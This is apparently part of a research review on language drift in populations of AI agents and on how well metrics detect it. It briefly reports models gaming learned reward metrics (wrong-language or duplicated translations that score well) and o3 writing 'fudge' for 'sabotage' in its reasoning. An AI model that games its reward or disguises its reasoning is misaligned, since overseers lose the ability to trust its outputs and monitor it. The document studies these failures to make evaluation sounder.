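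Models can also change their wording a great deal within one conversation, without further training. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many exchanges between two models became repetitive after some steps, with no instructions or shared memory. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics and found that each model tended towards its own style. Some styles were stronger than others, and models paired with Claude Haiku began to comment on the conversation, as Haiku does. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that at least 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual thanks and then to symbols, with a very small vocabulary.

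These changes come from the text already in the conversation, and a new conversation starts without them. To attribute a similar change to reward, researchers would need to compare the trained agents with untrained copies in conversations of the same length.

### A word's neighbours on MoltBook

MoltBook is a social network, launched in early 2026, on which AI agents post, comment and vote in topical forums. Its conversations do not update the models behind the agents. Lin and colleagues compared it with eight forums on Reddit and with PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board where people have written for decades. They divided the MoltBook and Reddit texts into weekly samples and 19 years of PTT texts into 171 monthly samples.

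For each platform they trained a small network to predict which words occur near one another. The training gives every word a vector, a list of 100 numbers, and words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The researchers first trained on the platform's whole text and then adjusted a copy to each time slice, so that the vectors from different slices would be comparable. A word's drift between slices $t$ and $t+1$ is

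$$d_t=1-\cos(v_t,v_{t+1})$$

where $v_t$ is its vector. Drift is zero if the vector keeps its direction, and grows as the word's surroundings change.

A second measure takes the word's 25 nearest neighbours in each slice and divides the number of words the two lists share by the number of different words across both. For example, with five neighbours instead of 25, the list for "crustafarian", a follower of a religion that agents founded on MoltBook, was "devout", "gospel", "scripture", "crustafarianism" and "temple" in week 6, and "moltatholic", "scripture", "exegesis", "devout" and "taoism" in week 11. The lists share two of eight different words, so the overlap is 0.25.

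| Measure | MoltBook | Reddit | PTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Average overlap of neighbours | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Persistence of drift | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.622 |
| Persistence over eight slices only | 0.167 | 0.021 | 0.039 |

Words on MoltBook drifted about twice as much as on the human forums. Judging by the overlap figures, a word on MoltBook kept roughly 11 of its 25 neighbours from one week to the next, compared with 14 on Reddit. Part of the difference is not due to change over time. When the researchers shuffled the time slices, the average drift was still 0.101 on MoltBook but only 0.017 on PTT. With a second method, which compares words within their sentences, drift on MoltBook was only 15% higher than on Reddit.

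The central claim of Lin and colleagues' paper is about persistence, the correlation between a word's drift in one interval and its drift in the next. They interpret high persistence as a sign that a community's past usage constrains its later usage. They conclude that words on MoltBook can remain popular without their meanings becoming stable.

This result depends on few words and very short histories. Of 6,990 words, Lin and colleagues used the 200 that drifted most, of which 199 had enough data. Eight weeks give each word seven values of drift and six pairs of successive values, too few for a stable correlation. When they cut the human histories to eight slices, persistence fell below MoltBook's, as the last row shows. They argue that the remaining gap between Reddit and MoltBook reflects a real difference, but the gap runs in the opposite direction from their main result. They also describe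 the 0.313 for Reddit as coming from an eight-week window and don't explain why it is so far above 0.021.

To check whether MoltBook's newness could explain its results, the researchers analysed a new Reddit forum about programming with AI. Persistence in the forum's first eight weeks was 0.082, lower than MoltBook's, but it was statistically significant in a test that shuffled the order of the weeks, while MoltBook's was not ($p=0.41$). The researchers acknowledge that only a study over several years could rule out age as an explanation.

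There is even less evidence about how individual words changed. Lin and colleagues followed 17 words, 11 of them from MoltBook, but for two of those 11 they list neighbours from only one time slice. "Scripture" and "devout" were among the closest neighbours of "crustafarian" from the beginning, although Lin and colleagues describe the word as dissolving into mainstream religious vocabulary.

### Changes without a change in any agent

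A word's neighbours also depend on who is writing. Suppose half of a forum's posts come from traders who use "token" for a digital coin, and half from engineers who use it for a piece of text. If the traders leave, the neighbours of "token" shift from "coin" towards "word", although nobody has used "token" in a new way.

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 377,018 posts in 42 MoltBook forums over 18 weeks. The forums' vocabularies moved apart, with the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) rising from 0.39 to 0.52. But agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not become more alike. Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined, with an average similarity of 0.47 to its posts, compared with 0.34 for another forum picked at random. Agents that fitted in also stayed somewhat longer. The agents' instructions may explain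 much of the match, but the data do not include them.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, likewise found that agents' later posts moved no closer to posts they had commented on than to random posts from the same day. Word sequences kept appearing and disappearing while the platform's average content stayed stable. Li, Li and Zhou write that MoltBook's agents have individual memory, whereas Lin and colleagues attribute the lack of settled meanings partly to the agents not having it. Researchers therefore need to test that explanation by varying the agents' memory directly.

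Repeated observation can distinguish some real changes from sampling noise. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled up to 750 MoltBook posts at a time on a fixed schedule and compared the results with shuffled versions. Word use was more alike in successive samples than in samples paired at random, but several other apparent patterns failed their controls. Even a pattern that passes its controls could reflect a change in the agents, the topics or the membership.

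### Do the agents still understand each other?

When people misunderstand each other, they often ask what was meant, and the reply gives an observer some evidence of understanding. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such exchanges in five MoltBook forums and five similar ones on Reddit. After a challenge such as "what do you mean", the original author returned to the discussion in 1.2% of cases on MoltBook and 40.9% on Reddit. The few agents that returned often gave a proper correction, and a separate experiment suggested that the platform's design contributed to the low return rate, since an agent has to see the criticism before it can respond. Observers therefore have little evidence of whether the agents understood each other.

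A forum post usually has no correct response against which to check a reader's understanding, unlike a message in the controlled games. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events and certifying the terms they apply alike. Understanding could also be tested in Diplomacy, because players act on what they read. Researchers could give the trained player's messages to untrained opponents and compare the opponents' moves with those of the player's usual partners. A broken promise may just be a lie, so the recipient's response to an offer or a request for support would be more useful evidence.

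## Whether likelihood, reference overlap and grounding probes can certify meaning

Lee and colleagues looked through the messages of one of their speakers and discovered that it was calling children "punk". Nobody can read every message an agent sends, so researchers also rely on automatic scores. A score can certify meaning only if messages whose meaning has shifted never score well. None of the usual scores meets this standard, but a good result on each still rules out some faults.

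### Likelihood depends on the topic as well as the grammar

A language model computes likelihood from the message alone. If a speaker swaps "left" and "right" throughout its directions, every direction becomes wrong, but the likelihood hardly changes because the two words are about equally common and fit the same sentences. Current models may make similar substitutions. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently wrote "fudge" in its reasoning when it meant "sabotage", and a sentence about fudging results is normal English.

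Likelihood is also an imperfect test of grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a message $m$ as a sum over everything its writer might have wanted to express:

$$p(m)=\sum_{c}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}p(m\mid c,g)\,p(g\mid c)\,p(c)$$

Here $c$ is the intended content, and $g$ is 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 if the writer makes a mistake. A message can therefore have a low probability because it contains a mistake or because people rarely express its content.

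In this model, a writer makes a mistake with a small probability $\epsilon$ and there are $K$ possible mistakes, so a sentence with one particular mistake is $\epsilon/K$ times as probable as the correct version. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 100, the mistake lowers the log-probability by $\log 10{,}000$, about 9.2. A correct sentence about something 10,000 times rarer would get the same score as the faulty one. Real models show the effect too. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon.

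Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English collections and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The share never exceeded 75% (guessing would give 50%) with either GPT-2 or the much larger Llama 3, even after corrections for length and word frequency. When they compared matched versions of the same sentence, the grammatical one scored higher about 80% of the time.

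Drift studies usually report the average likelihood over all messages, which also improves when a speaker merely moves to more common topics. A good average therefore rules out little besides a general collapse into improbable text. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, accordingly recommend perplexity only as a supporting measure. To measure structural drift, researchers should hold the content fixed, for instance by comparing a message with a version whose grammar someone has corrected.

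### A wrong word can score higher than a faithful paraphrase

We can illustrate BLEU with the human caption "a child sitting on a rock formation", supposing that the speaker that wrote "punk" had kept its grammar. Each fraction is the share of a message's word sequences that also occur in the caption.

| Message | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Four-word sequences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
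| a punk sitting on a rock formation | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64 |
| a kid sitting on a rock formation | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64 |
| a kid seated atop a boulder | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0 |

The score of 64 is the fourth root of 6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4, multiplied by 100. As in the relay, "kid" scores no higher than "punk". The last message is a faithful paraphrase, but it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the caption, so it scores zero. Many programs replace zero counts with small numbers, which would raise the paraphrase's score slightly but leave it far below the score for "punk".

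A second human caption can help, though nobody can collect every acceptable wording. If another person had written "a kid seated atop a boulder", the message with that wording would score 100, while the "punk" message would still score 64.

A change in one word barely affects the BLEU score of a whole collection. If a speaker reproduces 1,000 twelve-word captions perfectly, except that it writes "punk" for "child" in 35 of them, the score falls from 100 to no lower than 99.1. Each swap removes only one single-word match and at most two two-word, three three-word and four four-word matches. In most conditions of the translation relay, the English scores varied by more than this 0.9-point drop between training runs. A high BLEU score therefore rules out widespread changes in wording, but a few words may still have lost their meanings.

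### Embedding scores and model judges

Newer measures are designed to give "kid" due credit. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word in its context into an embedding (a list of numbers), then pairs each word with the one in the other text whose embedding is most similar. But embeddings can be similar when meanings are not. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) warns that this can happen even to sentences with opposite meanings.

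Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, tested how much such scores react when a sentence's meaning changes but its wording hardly does. Baral made 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, such as changing the French "doit" (must) to "peut" (may), which turns a duty into a permission. For an original sentence $s$, its edited version $s'$ and an unrelated sentence $u$, the margin is

$$\frac{\text{score}(s,s)-\text{score}(s,s')}{\text{score}(s,s)-\text{score}(s,u)}$$

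A margin of 0 means the edit leaves the score unchanged, and a margin of 1 means it lowers the score as much as an unrelated sentence would. The table's last column comes from a separate test in which five law students rated how well simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning.

| Measure | Margin | Correlation with the students' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in length | 0.011 | 0.64 |
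| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2 version) | 0.022 | 0.29 |
| Share of words in common | 0.079 | 0.30 |
| Language model as judge | 0.370 | 0.76 |
| Entailment model | 0.670 | 0.40 |

All seven embedding measures that Baral tested had margins below 0.04. The difference in length agreed with the students far better than BERTScore did, although it doesn't depend on which words are used. The rating scheme deducted a point for each error, and the most common error was omission, which also shortens the text. So a measure can agree well with human ratings and still fail to detect a reversed meaning.

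The judge gave the altered clauses an average of 6.7 points out of 10. Its margin rose from 0.42 to 0.69 when Baral replaced the detailed scoring instructions with a bare request, so the result depends heavily on the prompt. The entailment model, which estimates whether each sentence follows from the other, had the highest margin in the main comparison. But Baral did not test harmless rewordings, and a measure that penalised every edit would also get a high margin. Many of the edits also involve words like "must", "not" and "all", which are common in the data used to train entailment models.

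Exchanging "insurer" and "insured" is the edit most like the swaps seen in drift. Its average margin across 13 measures was only 0.035, compared with 0.333 for deleting a negation, though the exchange occurred in 14 sentences. *REBEAL* (2026) makes similar swaps, among other corruptions, in human reference translations and checks whether scores fall. BERTScore and the character-based chrF handled the other corruptions well, but their scores rose on average when entities were swapped. Measures trained to predict translation quality were more robust.

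A text can earn some credit even if it doesn't depend on its input. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that turn brain recordings into language, found that fixed outputs that did not depend on the recordings still received non-trivial BERTScores. Drift researchers could run the same control by scoring one stock caption against every picture.

### What a picture can and cannot check

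A grounding probe compares the message with the picture, so it can detect "ball" used for "kite" without reference text. How often it does so depends on the other pictures in the test. Suppose a speaker swaps these two words in every message, and 1% of other photographs fit the false message better than the right photograph does. With 19 random distractors, none would fit better for $0.99^{19}$, or 83%, of the false messages, and the probe would still retrieve the right photograph. A stricter test would include a picture of the same girl with a ball.

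The probe's training also limits what it can detect, as with the answering network that rated gibberish about as relevant as normal questions. Many recent probes use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. According to *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024), CLIP excels at matching a bag of words with a picture but ignores syntax and the logical connections between words. A CLIP-based probe might accept "the dog is holding the girl" for a picture of a girl holding a dog.

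Some statements describe things a picture cannot show, such as that Mike is Jenny's brother or that she will return the kite tomorrow. If a speaker and listener changed the meaning of "brother" or "tomorrow", the probe's score might stay the same.

Like the likelihood scores, a probe that uses only the target picture can't detect ambiguity. A probe that compares two pictures that both show the dog reveals the ambiguity by giving each a probability of about one half for "the girl has a dog". That result doesn't show whether the trained listener has to guess or follows a private rule.

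### Why pragmatic drift cannot be measured without a listener

The earlier speaker, which mentions Mike's hat when the target is the darker picture and Jenny when it is the lighter one, could be paired with either of two listeners. The first interprets the sentences as a person would and is right half the time. The second has learned the speaker's rule and is always right, and only this pair has drifted pragmatically.

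Let $D(m,i,j,e)$ be any measure that depends only on the messages $m$, the targets $i$, the distractors $j$ and the reference texts $e$. All four are the same for both listeners, so $D$ is too, even though the gap between the trained listener and people, $\Delta$, is 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other. No such measure can distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the listener. The likelihood and overlap scores that Lazaridou and colleagues used are of this type, so they could not have shown how the trained listener understood "Mike has a hat".

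A measure without a listener can still show that messages could carry a private signal. In this example, a researcher could notice that the target's brightness perfectly predicts which true sentence the speaker sends. This wouldn't show that any listener uses the signal. People's word choice also depends on many features of a picture that they never mention.

The trained listener may succeed because the messages are clear, so testing it alone isn't enough. Researchers also need a comparison with people or a reasonable stand-in for them.

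### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A detector that works on ordinary messages can fail once a speaker trains on its score, because training reinforces any message that scores well, even if the score is wrong. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1% of bad messages, and a speaker tries 500 different bad ones during training. The chance that the detector accepts at least one is $1-0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%. The reward then makes the speaker more likely to send that message again.

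Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (*Mending the Holes*, 2026) trained the translation model LLaMAX with scores from MetricX as the reward. MetricX is a network that can estimate translation quality without a human reference. They then added two checks to the reward. In the table, spBLEU is BLEU computed on word fragments, and xCOMET is another learned quality measure, set to its minimum when the output is in the wrong language. Human translations averaged 62 tokens.

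| Reward | Wrong language (%) | Tokens per translation | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67 | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43 | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96 | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44 | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

MetricX doesn't reliably penalise a good translation into the wrong language, and after training the model routinely produced such translations. A language detector fixed this, but the translations were still too long. Their spBLEU was lower than before training even though xCOMET had risen, so a second learned measure would not have revealed the fault. A word-alignment check, which rewards translations that cover the words of the source without adding others, brought the length close to that of human translations and raised spBLEU above its level before training.

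A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to exploit a different weakness in MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also compare a translation with a reference placed after it in the input, so it treated the second copy as a reference for the first.

These repairs addressed only weaknesses that Liu and colleagues had already noticed, so others may remain. The complete reward still produced a better translator. The translations' average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model not used in the training, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100.

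Changing the detector for the final evaluation helps only if the new one differs enough from the old one. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that using one translation metric to filter training data or choose outputs also distorts the scores of related metrics.

Image probes have the same problem. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) reports that captioners trained on CLIP's score often repeated words. The researchers addressed this with a grammar detector trained on captions they had damaged by repeating, removing, inserting and shuffling words. *CCCaption* (2026) describes a later approach that rewards captions for how well they support answers to questions, which avoids some of the ways captioners can exploit model judges. It also warns that reinforcement learning has made captions wordy and prone to describing things that are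 not in the image.

Once a detector is part of the reward in a drift experiment, its score measures how well training worked, so evidence about meaning has to come from something else. The relay was a small-scale example, in which the speaker with the better NLL had the worse BLEU score.

### Rating a message and acting on it

People can rate a message or act on it, and the two tests can give opposite results. A rater who sees only the target would approve of "the girl has a dog", but a listener would have to guess which target it meant. The same rater would object to "girl holding kite kite", which the listener would understand.

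*Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) scores a description based on how likely readers are to identify the colour it describes. Online workers read the description and chose the colour it fitted best from a small set. The method assumes that style contributes nothing to successful communication, so it needs a separate check on grammar.

Because tests with people are expensive, researchers often use a network that never trained with the speaker as the listener. In *ShapeGlot* (2019), such a network identified the object a speaker described 92.2% of the time, compared with 78.7% for people. The speaker planned its descriptions using an internal listener of similar design, which may have favoured the network. The network did rank the speakers correctly, since both the network and people did best with this speaker. People were 10.4 points more accurate with this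 speaker than with one that didn't plan this way.

A network listener's bias can also depend on who wrote the message. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024), the best network listener interpreted 69.2% of human descriptions correctly, compared with 87.6% for people. But in one condition, two network listeners did better than people on descriptions written by the model LLaVA-1.5. Testing with a network could therefore underestimate how clear human English is and overestimate how clear a model's English is. Wright and Suhr use machine scores to choose between versions of a speaker during development, then include human listeners in the final test.

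### Two proposals from 2026

Tavakolian and colleagues' review, published in August 2026, covers systems that transmit the meaning of a text or picture instead of its exact form. It concludes that no single measure suits every purpose and that the field has no standard reference for meaning. The review uses "semantic drift" in a different sense, to mean a mismatch that develops between sender and receiver, for example when an update changes only one of them. Two agents that developed a private code together would have no such mismatch.

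One measure in the review does not require the receiver to have a reference text. The sender transmits an embedding of the original sentence along with the message, and the receiver compares that embedding with one of the decoded sentence. Communication counts as failed if their similarity is below a chosen threshold. Baral's results suggest that this check would miss many reversals, because sentence embeddings used less than 4% of their range when an edit turned a duty into a permission.

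The review also lists measures based on action, such as whether the receiver of "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow" makes the right booking. This catches a wrong destination or date, which a similarity score might miss. However, a sender and receiver that trained together could pass this test using a private code, so it tests ordinary meaning only if the receiver learned English elsewhere.

The protocol that *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* proposed in February 2026 certifies terms individually. Two agents see the same events, such as posts on a website, and each decides whether a term like "harmful" applies, does not apply, or neither. Suppose both give a definite answer in $k$ cases and contradict each other in $c$ of them. From these counts the protocol calculates an upper limit on the true contradiction rate, known as the Wilson bound:

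$$u=\frac{1}{k+z^2}\left(c+\frac{z^2}{2}+z\sqrt{\frac{c\,(k-c)}{k}+\frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.645. A term is certified if $u$ is at most a chosen maximum, such as 5%, and both agents gave definite answers often enough. The agents then use only certified terms in decisions that require agreement.

With no contradictions, the formula reduces to $z^2/(k+z^2)$, so a maximum of 5% requires at least 52 comparisons. With one contradiction, it requires 87. The paper states as a theorem that a certified term's true contradiction rate is at or below the maximum with at least 95% probability, but the Wilson bound is only approximate. A term with a true rate just above 5% would produce no contradictions in 52 comparisons about 7% of the time, since $0.95^{52}$ is 0.069. An exact calculation would require 59 comparisons.

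The researchers tested the protocol on simulated agents with six colour terms and on two language models with six terms for moderating content.

| Agents | Disagreement, all terms (%) | Disagreement, certified terms (%) | Terms certified, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, same meanings | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Simulated, some meanings changed | 7.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Simulated, random meanings | 40.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
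| Two fine-tuned language models | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2 |

Certification removed terms, which cut disagreement by 72% when some meanings had changed and by 96% when meanings were random. In 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings, no term passed, so the agents reached the 96% reduction with almost no shared vocabulary left. Certifying nothing was the right outcome in those runs, but it doesn't help the agents communicate.

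The researchers deliberately trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model on different labels. Disagreement fell by 51%, but only "benign" and "sensitive" passed certification. The agents lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator would need. The final test had 50 events, so the two certified terms allow at most 100 comparisons, and a contradiction rate of 2.6% is only one or two contradictions.

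The protocol assumes that agents answer honestly and that the sampled events cover the situations in which they will use a term. It tests two agents on single terms, so the agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but still disagree on "high-risk".

The protocol's main limitation for language drift is that it tests whether agents agree with each other, not with people. Two agents that both call kites "balls" would never contradict each other, so "ball" would pass. If a term fails, one proposed repair is to have an agent adopt the usage of whichever agent has made more definite judgments about the term. This could spread a drifted meaning to an agent that still used the word normally.

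Researchers could avoid these problems by replacing one agent with people, or with a copy of the speaker from before reward training. A certified term would then probably have kept its original meaning in the sampled situations. Pragmatic drift could still go unnoticed, because a speaker and a person can agree on which pictures "dog" applies to but disagree about what the speaker implies by mentioning the dog.

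The table shows what each detector can find when it has played no part in training.

| Detector | Structural drift | Semantic drift | Pragmatic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Yes, if the content stays fixed | Only if the wrong word is unusual in its sentence | No |
| BLEU | Yes, but mixed with other changes in wording | Widespread changes, but synonyms also count as errors | No |
| Embedding similarity | Partly | Poorly when only one word changes | No |
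| Entailment model or model judge | A judge can check grammar if the prompt asks for it | Often, but a judge's score depends on the prompt | No |
| Grounding probe | Poorly | Yes, for visible differences that the comparison pictures test | No, but it can expose ambiguity if it uses the distractor |
| Human ratings | Yes | Yes, if raters know what the message should describe | No, but raters who see both pictures can notice ambiguity |
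| Certification of terms against human judgments | No | Yes, for the terms and situations tested | No |
| Separately trained listener that acts on messages | Only if it prevents understanding | Only if it leads to a wrong action | Partly, in comparison with the joint listener and with a control for skill |
| People who act on messages | Only if it prevents understanding | Only if it leads to a wrong action | Yes, in comparison with the joint listener, if the messages are fluent and true and skill is controlled for |
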